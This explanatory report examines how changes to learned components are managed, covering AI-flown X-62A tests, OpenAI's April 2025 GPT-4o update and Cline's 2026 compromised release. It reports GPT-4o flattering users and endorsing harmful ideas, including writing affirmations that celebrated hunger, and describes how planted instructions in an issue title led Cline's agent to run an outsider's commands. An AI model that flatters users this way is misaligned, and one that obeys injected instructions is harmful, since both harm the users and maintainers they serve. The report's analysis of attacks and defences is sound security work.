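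The arrangement made testing fast. The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, reported that the agents flew 12 times in December 2022 and that engineers could swap one for another in minutes. They could also revise an agent using data from one flight and fly it again within hours. Across 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). In September 2023 an agent flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

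Calspan had said that the experimental system was not critical to flight safety, which seems to contradict Kohler's "flight-critical". Both descriptions can be right, because the software was flying the jet but the jet could fly safely without it. It matters more whether any of the changed lines were in the trips or in the mechanism that disconnects the AI. Gray said the team had not changed the trips, but no breakdown of the 100,000 lines is public. The 2022 upgrade also replaced computers and software around the trips. As with Ariane 5's reused guidance software, engineers would have needed to check that the trips still worked properly with the replacements.

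Safety pilots didn't have to disengage the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports the same for the earlier flights and counts 21 of them. This is weak evidence about the agents themselves. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 times, the record would be consistent with a pilot needing to step in on as many as 13% of flights. Public accounts also don't give the number of times the automatic safeguards tripped, and the results of the dogfights are classified.

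The flights revealed faults that simulation had missed. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how test pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively before firing its gun, and how engineers added a constraint on its approach. The safety trips let the team find such problems in the air at an acceptable risk.

Other aircraft are harder for this design to guard against. The jets came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph, and if that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. Shield AI's rules for breaking off a fight include a minimum altitude of 10,000 ft and a minimum separation of 1,000 ft. At that closing speed, a safety pilot who waited until the jets were 1,000 ft apart would have had less than 0.6 seconds to act. Safe separation must therefore have depended heavily on planning the flight paths in advance. The team also built up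 gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose encounters. Public descriptions of the trips mention no minimum distance from other aircraft, so Gray's judgement that every test was low risk probably relied on this planning as well.

Newer tests have given the agents more to do. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes missile-evasion tests, again with pilots aboard who could disengage the AI. In April 2026 an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft, completing 27 intercepts over eight flights (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in parallel tests, the school tried a third-party agent and new rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. A misleading infrared reading could send an agent after the wrong target, but it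 shouldn't affect a safety trip that measures the jet's own speed or g-force.

### The cost of false interventions

Like TCAS II's alerts, a safeguard that acts early enough for the worst cases will also interrupt harmless ones. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried to soften these interruptions on the X-62A. Their filter gradually blends the pilot's command with a safe one:

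command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The backup command starts a level turn away from danger. The computer continually predicts the aircraft's path through this turn, and h is the smallest safety margin along that path. The constant β determines how quickly the pilot's share falls as the margin shrinks. If β makes λ 0.5 at a margin of 500 ft, then λ is 0.25 at 1,000 ft and about 0.06 at 2,000 ft. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

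In September 2024 the researchers ran 14 tests over five flights, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. The filter kept the jet within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the filter's model represents. That model treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind, so the mathematical guarantee applies to the real jet only approximately.

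The filter also began to intervene fairly far from the minimum altitude, and when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but chose to leave the pilot more authority. These flights didn't test the filter with an AI pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had put a related filter around a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

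On a road, a needless intervention can cause a crash. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents while its software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but the number of rear-end collisions makes Uber's worry about false alarms easier to understand.

Changing the model can also change whether a safeguard is worth its false alarms. Suppose the driving software misses a pedestrian once in a million miles, and an emergency braking system catches every miss but also brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles. The system then makes 100 needless stops for each pedestrian it saves. If one needless stop in 50 leads to a rear-end crash, it causes two such crashes per pedestrian saved. Most people would accept that, because rear-end crashes are usually much less serious. If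 retraining then reduces the software's misses to one in ten million miles, the same braking system causes 20 rear-end crashes per pedestrian saved.

The developer could restrict the safeguard to the most dangerous situations or give it better sensors. Uber had less reason to make this trade-off after the crash. It reported no increase in false alarms when it removed the one-second delay, although its cars were by then driving no faster than 25 mph.

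## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the cases so far, the organisation that changed a learned component usually also controlled the system around it. But when a company builds on a hosted language model, the supplier can change the model while the company's own code stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and user trials, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

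### Aliases and dated versions

A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers. An insurer that wants to sort customers' letters might write a program that sends the supplier each letter, the name of a model and a prompt of instructions. The program reads the text that the supplier sends back and files the letter. The insurer never receives the model's weights. It writes the prompt and the code that reads the answers, and adjusts both to suit the behavior of the model it tested.

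A program can name a model by a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which refers to one particular model, or by an alias, such as gpt-4o, which points to whichever version the supplier chooses. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer knew that gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 version but couldn't tell when that had begun. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that it moved to a new model in June, August, October and November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products.

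OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* warns that the same prompt may work differently in different versions of a model, and advises developers to pin a version and build their own tests. Pinning prevents an alias from switching developers to a newer version, but the supplier can still change the software that runs the model. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault in how they processed images. The models kept their names, and OpenAI recommended that developers who used images rerun their tests. Suppliers may also change the model itself, for example to block a new way of getting around its safety training. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that users have no practical way to verify that a pinned version stays the same.

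Dated versions also expire. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o's August and November 2024 versions on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Using the alias doesn't always help, since gpt-5 and its dated version both shut down on December 11, 2026. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the old GPT-4o versions, so a developer who fixed the version to avoid small changes will face a large one. The developer can compare the two models directly only until the old one shuts down.

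### New training signals

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Post-training shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Engineers train the model on good example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

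The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Changes that pass when tested separately can still fail when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The main signal starts with all the weight, and two proposed changes each move 20% of the total to user approval. With either change alone, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery.

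OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. One user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It also said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

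Both accounts cover only ChatGPT. Developers could also use an alias that pointed to ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o, so applications that used the alias may have received the update too. Applications that used a dated version should not have.

### Why the update passed

Before the release, OpenAI used test sets to evaluate the model's personality and skills such as maths and coding. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, and an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. Results on the test sets were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

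The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. If the model had learned to flatter users, the flattery that made it harmful would also have raised its ratings in the trial.

OpenAI's expert testers also talked with the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good user results and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

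OpenAI's release process relied on the existing tests covering whatever an update could change, and that assumption stopped holding. The lack of a sycophancy test had mattered less with earlier versions because the main reward signal kept sycophancy down. When OpenAI diluted that signal, it kept the same tests, which were no longer adequate. A change impact analysis of which behaviours the reward signal had been restraining might have found the gap before release.

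OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. Its blocking tests had previously focused on direct harms, with separate checks on frontier models for severe risks such as help with bioweapons. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

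The new test addresses the fault that OpenAI now knows about. OpenAI's promise to block releases based on testers' judgement, even when the measurements look good, is more useful against faults that nobody has thought to measure. But the promise will be hard to apply, because testers can probably find something slightly odd in most new models, and OpenAI hasn't published a rule for deciding when a vague doubt is enough to block a release.

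### Prime numbers and quotation marks

Two years earlier, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the two versions.

According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first version of the paper reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%, but all 500 numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argued that both versions were guessing, so the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability.

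Chen and colleagues' revised test, which gave the 84.0% figure, used 500 primes and 500 non-primes. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right about 70% of the non-primes. About two-thirds of the non-primes in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so the model could have recognised those from the last digit and guessed the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, which would explain why they saw only guessing. They were probably right that neither version could properly test for primes, but the March version had a shallow skill that the June version didn't show.

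Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in a model's behaviour can harm developers as much as a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step. This raised the March version's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the June version's by only 0.1, because the June version did not follow the instruction and gave answers averaging four characters.

Their programming test shows the same problem more clearly. The share of answers that passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version put quotation marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. The model had become better at programming, but a product that ran its answers directly would have stopped working.

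The June version was also harder to trick into answering dangerous questions. Under one popular attack, the March version answered 78% of them and the June version answered 31%. A developer who stayed on the March version to keep a prompt working would have missed this improvement.

### Regressions between versions

Average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers an update has broken. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on 10,000 cases, and 3% of all cases newly fail. The new version must then have fixed 5%, because 90 − 3 + 5 = 92. The net gain is 200 correct answers, even though 300 answers that used to be right are now wrong. Those 300 are 3% of all cases, but 3.3% of the 9,000 that the old version got right. Researchers use both measures, so their figures aren't always comparable.

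On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all its answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong. The upper figure applies if no wrong answer was replaced by another wrong answer.

Some answers also change by chance. Chen and colleagues ran each version of a smaller model, GPT-3.5, twice on an opinion survey. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, while 27% of answers differed between the two versions. A developer should therefore run the old version twice before attributing every difference to an update.

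Newer models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how successive versions of four model families graded search results when given the same prompts. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 corrected 21.8% of the grades but changed 6.7% from right to wrong. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini changed 28.0% from right to wrong, and the smaller update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash did so for 2.3%.

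The effect of an upgrade also depended on the prompt. On one of the two test sets, the move to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 60.3% to 38.7% when the model gave the grade in response to a single prompt. When the model instead answered a list of questions about each result, agreement rose from 50.4% to 51.4%. These results cover one task, and a model that disagrees with a human grader by one point isn't always wrong. But they show why developers can't judge from a supplier's average score whether an upgrade is safe for their own use.

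### Training a new version to keep old successes

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) named regressions "negative flips" and proposed a way to reduce them. They showed that regressions can occur without any change in design or data. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights were both 78.3% accurate, yet they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would break about 5.2% of the answers and fix about as many.

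Their method adds a penalty to the new model's training for each example:

penalty = (α + β × r) × D

D measures how far the new model's output is from the old model's. The value of r is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the constants α and β set the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from a correct old answer is six times the penalty for departing from a wrong one. Training therefore pushes the new model strongly to keep its predecessor's correct answers and leaves it freer to correct the mistakes.

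In an experiment that trained the same type of classifier twice, the method cut regressions from 6.44% to 2.35% of images. It raised the new model's overall error rate only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many models reduced regressions further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights.

*MUSCLE* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. After the supplier updates the underlying model, engineers train a small add-on, called an adapter, to keep the new model's gains while preserving answers the old one got right. Like Yan and colleagues' method, this requires access to the weights. It also protects only the behaviour in its training examples, so it would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery unless OpenAI had included conversations in which the old model did not flatter the user.

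A developer might instead keep both versions running and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested ways to identify those requests, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. No single signal worked best for every task and upgrade. They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model in three cases. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems on a 164-problem programming test. In the other two, the old model's own mistakes largely cancelled out the benefit. For a hosted model, this approach also ends when the supplier retires the old version.

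### Worse answers from an unchanged model

The quality of a model's answers can fall even when its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

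In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to go there again, which makes such a fault hard to find from outside. If every request had an independent 16% chance of going wrong, a developer who sent 20 test requests would have a 97% chance of encountering the fault. If routing always sent the same developer to the same server, the chance would be 16%, however many requests the developer sent. One customer could therefore see a serious problem while another, using the same model name, saw none.

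Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had taken too long to notice the faults. It serves Claude on several kinds of hardware and through its own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, so a test on one route is weak evidence about the others. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't check this, though the three faults are a plausible explanation for the complaints.

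A similar episode followed in March and April 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes caused it, each affecting different users at different times, while the model's weights and the API were unaffected. Some users felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints, according to Fortune (2026), and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". A fixed model version would not have protected Claude Code users, because the model version had not changed.

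### What a developer can test

A developer can save real requests with known good answers, run them on the old and new versions, and count the regressions. If 300 representative cases produce none, the 3/n rule used for Waymo's mileage gives an upper bound of 1% on the regression rate. The developer should run the cases through the whole application, including the code that reads the answers, to catch faults like GPT-4's quotation marks. The developer also needs to keep the cases somewhere they control. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its hosted testing tools and directed customers to another product.

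Saved test cases are much less useful against a change that the developer hasn't imagined. A file of insurance letters, however large, wouldn't reveal that a model had begun to flatter people. Open-ended conversations with the new version might help, if someone reads them and has the authority to delay the switch. Fixed limits in the developer's own code remain useful whatever has changed, especially if the model can take actions such as publishing software.

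Developers can sometimes detect that a model has changed without knowing how it changed. Some suppliers return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that compares these values over time and can detect a single step of further training. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't provide them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops tests for users without special access. If either kind of test raised an alarm, a developer would know to rerun the saved cases, but not whether the change was harmful.

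Only the supplier can see which reward signals it changed, what doubts its testers had, and which server handled a request. Only the supplier can compare a new version with a retired one, and it can look for complaints across all its customers. Developers therefore depend on the supplier to tell them about changes. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so a developer who tested only after announcements would have had no reason to test that week. Developers would depend less on the supplier if they ran their saved test cases every day, from more than one account and through each cloud service the application uses.

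## Cline's automated issue handling and the compromised release of 2026

Developers also use language models to run their software projects. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source programming assistant, set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. The agent was a language model that could run commands and use other tools. Eight weeks later an outsider used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

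### From a bug report to a release

An open-source project usually keeps its code in a repository on a site such as GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue. GitHub also runs the project's workflows, which are files of commands triggered by events such as a new issue or by a schedule, such as every night. One workflow might label issues, and another might build the program and publish it to npm, a registry from which users install software. The publishing workflow needs a credential, often a secret token. To save time, workflows store downloaded components in a cache and reuse them on the next run.

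It is safe to let strangers write issues if the scripts that process them treat the text as data. For example, a script might add the label "crash" to any issue with that word in its title. If the title also contains a command, the script still only looks for the word. The argument fails if the script inserts the title into a command line, because the computer may then run part of the title as a command. Programmers prevent this by passing the title as a separate value, much like the parameterised queries that David C describes for databases, and a reviewer can check this by reading the script.

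The shared cache relies on a related assumption. Workflows on a project's main branch normally run only code the maintainers have accepted, so it seems safe for one workflow to reuse what another has stored.

### An agent that anyone could instruct

Cline added its agent on December 21, 2025. The workflow sent each new issue to Anthropic's model Claude, which was supposed to write a first response and reduce the maintainers' workload. The agent therefore seems to have taken over a job from people rather than from an older script.

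Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands, which can do almost anything on the machine running the workflow. The agent's GitHub permissions were narrow. It could read the repository but not change it, and it could write to issues.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how these settings exposed Cline's releases. The workflow put the issue's title into Claude's instructions, so an outsider could plant instructions in the title, an attack known as prompt injection. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude followed the planted instructions every time. An attacker could then run code on the workflow's machine and use the shared cache to reach the workflow that published a nightly test version of Cline.

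That workflow's publishing credentials also worked for Cline's ordinary releases. Two of the stores that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single product, and on npm Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

The danger was already public. Aikido Security had described the same kind of misconfiguration on December 4, 17 days before Cline added the agent.

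### The disclosure and the release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; three later attempts to reach Cline also fail |
| January 28 | An unknown person opens an issue with planted instructions in Cline's repository |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
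| February 17 | Someone publishes an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, on npm |

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports the January 28 attack, having recovered the deleted issue from an archive. The attack came 12 days before Khan's article, so the article can't have caused it. Bargury thinks the attacker probably copied the method from Khan's then-public test repository. Khan denies having openly tested the flaw on Cline's own repository, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release workflow between January 31 and February 3. This evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that the January attacker stole the token used in February.

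Cline could still have prevented the release after February 9. It tried to revoke the npm token but deleted the wrong one, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. The page didn't display the exposed token, which still worked. Kelly and McDermid's rule that a repair is itself a change applies here. Cline could have tested the repair by trying the exposed token to confirm that npm rejected it.

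Version 2.3.0 appeared at 3:26 am Pacific time. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), its only change was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 am and marked the compromised one as deprecated seven minutes later. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

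*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. The figure is plausible, because another security company, Socket, put normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. The download count doesn't show how many people got OpenClaw, since one person or build server can download a package several times.

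The advisory rates the incident as low severity, and Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked. Bargury objects that the severity is "as high as it gets". The rating fits the harm that occurred but understates the risk, because the same token could have delivered malicious software to the same users, and OpenClaw itself can have wide access to a computer.

### What a change impact analysis should have reopened

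Cline had limited the agent's access to the repository, which is a sensible precaution for an ordinary script. A script that labels issues runs only the commands in its file, so a reviewer can judge its permissions by reading those commands. The agent, however, chose its commands after reading a stranger's text, so its permissions had to be safe for anything a stranger might ask it to do.

| Question for the analysis | Ordinary labelling script | Cline's agent |
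|---|---|---|
| Who can write its input? | Anyone, but the text can't give orders | Anyone, and the text can give orders |
| Which tools can it use? | The commands in its file | A shell, file editing and web access |
| What does it share with other workflows? | A cache, which its commands leave alone | The same cache, which an outsider could now alter |
| Which credentials can those workflows use? | Publishing tokens, out of an outsider's reach | The same tokens, now within reach |

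Under Kelly and McDermid's procedure, the agent would cast doubt on the assumption that the main branch runs only code the maintainers have accepted, and therefore on every workflow that relied on that assumption, including the nightly release. A review limited to changed files would have missed the release workflow because nobody had edited it.

Cline's human approval for production releases also failed as a safeguard, because anyone with the nightly token could publish a production release without it. Cline's first reply to Khan had credited this approval with reducing exposure. The weakness existed before Cline added the agent, but the agent gave outsiders a way to exploit it.

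### How common the pattern is

Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (*GHAgentCI*, 2026) searched about 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found that 6,345 (3.2%) had used coding agents in workflows at some point. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old. About a third of current agent workflows sort issues or contributions, as Cline's did.

Of the agent workflows that issues or comments can trigger, 85% restrict who can trigger them. Cline had turned this restriction off. Only 19% state which permissions the workflow's GitHub token has. The others may still have safe defaults, but a reviewer can't confirm this from the workflow file.

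In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 13,392 workflows that used AI tools. They found 881 in which an outsider's text could influence an agent or a later script, and only 41% of those had an effective restriction. They confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496 workflows, or 3.7% of the total. In 86.5% of these 496, the outsider's text could come from an issue's title or body.

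That is much lower than 85%, but the two groups measured different things. Most of Wang and colleagues' confirmed cases use a general tool for sending text to a model, which Ogenrwot and colleagues probably left out of their figures. Ogenrwot and colleagues also counted restrictions without testing whether they worked.

Many of the 496 cases are probably less serious than Cline's. An outsider who makes a workflow apply the wrong label has exploited it, but can't necessarily use it to publish software. Even serious cases can be hard to report. Of the 187 previously unknown flaws that Wang and colleagues prioritized, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting them.

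### Remedies and their limits

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran prompt injection attacks in real workflows where agents review code from outside contributors. For each defence, they measured how many of nine attacks still worked and how many of five ordinary reviews the agent could still do.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews still possible |
|---|---|---|
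| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the repository credential on the machine | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove files that the agent might read as instructions | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not approve or merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The first three defences together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The first three, and accept only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

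The setup in the last row blocks all nine attacks partly because they came from untrusted authors, whom the agent no longer serves. An agent that only advises can't merge bad code itself, but an attacker can still manipulate its advice, and a busy maintainer may follow it.

Better models help, but a better model alone is weak evidence that a system is safe. In Isbarov and colleagues' comparison, three Claude models resisted every counted attack that was placed in the text of an issue or contribution. But Cline's agent, which ran on a different Claude model, Opus 4.5, followed Khan's instructions every time. Isbarov and colleagues also ran each attack only five times, and an attack that fails five times in a row could still succeed as often as 43% of the time.

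Read-only permissions would not have prevented the compromise, since Cline's agent already had read-only access to the code. Khan recommended removing the agent's shell and its ability to edit files. Even an agent with no tools can cause harm if a later script acts on its answer, as in 84.5% of Wang and colleagues' confirmed cases. A workflow can limit this harm by checking the answer against a fixed list, which restores a stated bound on output. If it accepts only "bug", "question" or "feature request", a stranger can at worst get an issue mislabelled.

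Separate credentials address the next stage of the attack. Khan advised Cline to publish nightly versions under a different name, with credentials that can't publish ordinary releases, and to stop using the cache in release workflows. Cline removed the cache from its publishing workflows and moved npm publishing to temporary credentials, which GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) had recommended five months earlier because they leave no long-lived token to steal.

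Temporary credentials would have made a token stolen in January useless by February 17, but they would not stop an attacker who controls the release workflow from publishing while it runs. A project also has to disable its old tokens, as Optimism's *Stop Rotating npm Tokens. Delete Them* points out. Likhith reports that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used temporary credentials, although the advisory presents them as a change made after the incident. If Likhith is right, the old token still worked while Cline was publishing with temporary credentials.

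A maintainer can also approve each run before the agent starts. This blocks an attack if the maintainer notices it, but an approved run still carries the full risk, and checking every issue takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

Approving a release has another limit, because an approval often covers a single file but the run also reads others. In 20 public repositories, Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, found that 296 of 542 code changes affecting a file the run would read left the approved file untouched. In one demonstration, a one-line edit to another file reduced the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check of the approved file still passed. Hossen proposes that approvals cover every repository file the run reads, which would require a new approval after about one change in ten. This would catch the edited file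 but not an altered cache like Cline's, because the cache is stored outside the repository's files.

Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged version 2.3.0 after 14 minutes, and the company's default two-day waiting period would have outlasted the incident. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

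### Would a bill of materials have flagged the change?

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, typically with their versions and suppliers, so that users can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. Two widely used formats support this, CycloneDX since 2023 and SPDX since 2024. Their AI fields mainly describe the model itself, including its type, training data, measured performance and known limitations.

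A bill of materials would probably not have flagged Cline's new agent, because the agent sorted issues and was not part of the product. The list would have been the same before and after December 21. Adding Claude to it would have identified the model but not the shell access, the open trigger or the shared cache. A model's name may also stay the same when its behaviour changes, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The unauthorised release might have passed too, because OpenClaw arrived through an installation step, which a tool that reads only the declared components could miss.

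GitHub Agentic Workflows provide a more useful record, since files in this format can list an agent's model, tools, secrets, network access and permissions. Ogenrwot and colleagues found the format in only 506 of the 6,345 repositories that had used agents. In other repositories, an agent may appear only as one command in an ordinary workflow file. Ready-made components from AI companies are easier to find, but their share of new agent workflows fell from 74% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third quarter of 2026. An inventory that searches only for these components will therefore miss more and more agents.

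Cline's public workflow file already showed that anyone could trigger an agent with shell access, and Khan had found the flaw by the end of December. A better inventory would have helped only if it had led someone at Cline to act, for example by adding a rule that bars any agent that shares a cache with a release workflow from reading text written by strangers.

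## When AI laboratories test an updated model again

Cline had no rule for deciding which changes needed a new safety review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one for their own models. Their published policies cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and the companies assess major new models for these risks. A full assessment can involve outside experts and laboratory studies, so no company repeats it for every update, and each policy sets triggers for a new one.

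### The triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every publicly deployed model. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses greater risk from misalignment or automated research.

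Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. The current rules for Risk Reports contain neither figure. Anthropic (2026) records that it had earlier extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, after once finishing evaluations three days late.

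OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, and changes such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below its "High" threshold, the result ordinarily needs no extra safety measures.

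OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adds procedures for complying with European and Californian law. For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report if something has materially undermined the reasons for accepting those risks. The framework's examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and a serious incident.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. To check for this, Google screens models that have had further training by their size, origin, input types and general benchmark scores, and may also run lighter versions of its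 risk tests.

| Possible trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | "Significantly more capable" public model | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Material gain that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risks |
| Added compute | No figure since February 2026 | No figure | No figure, but screening considers model size |
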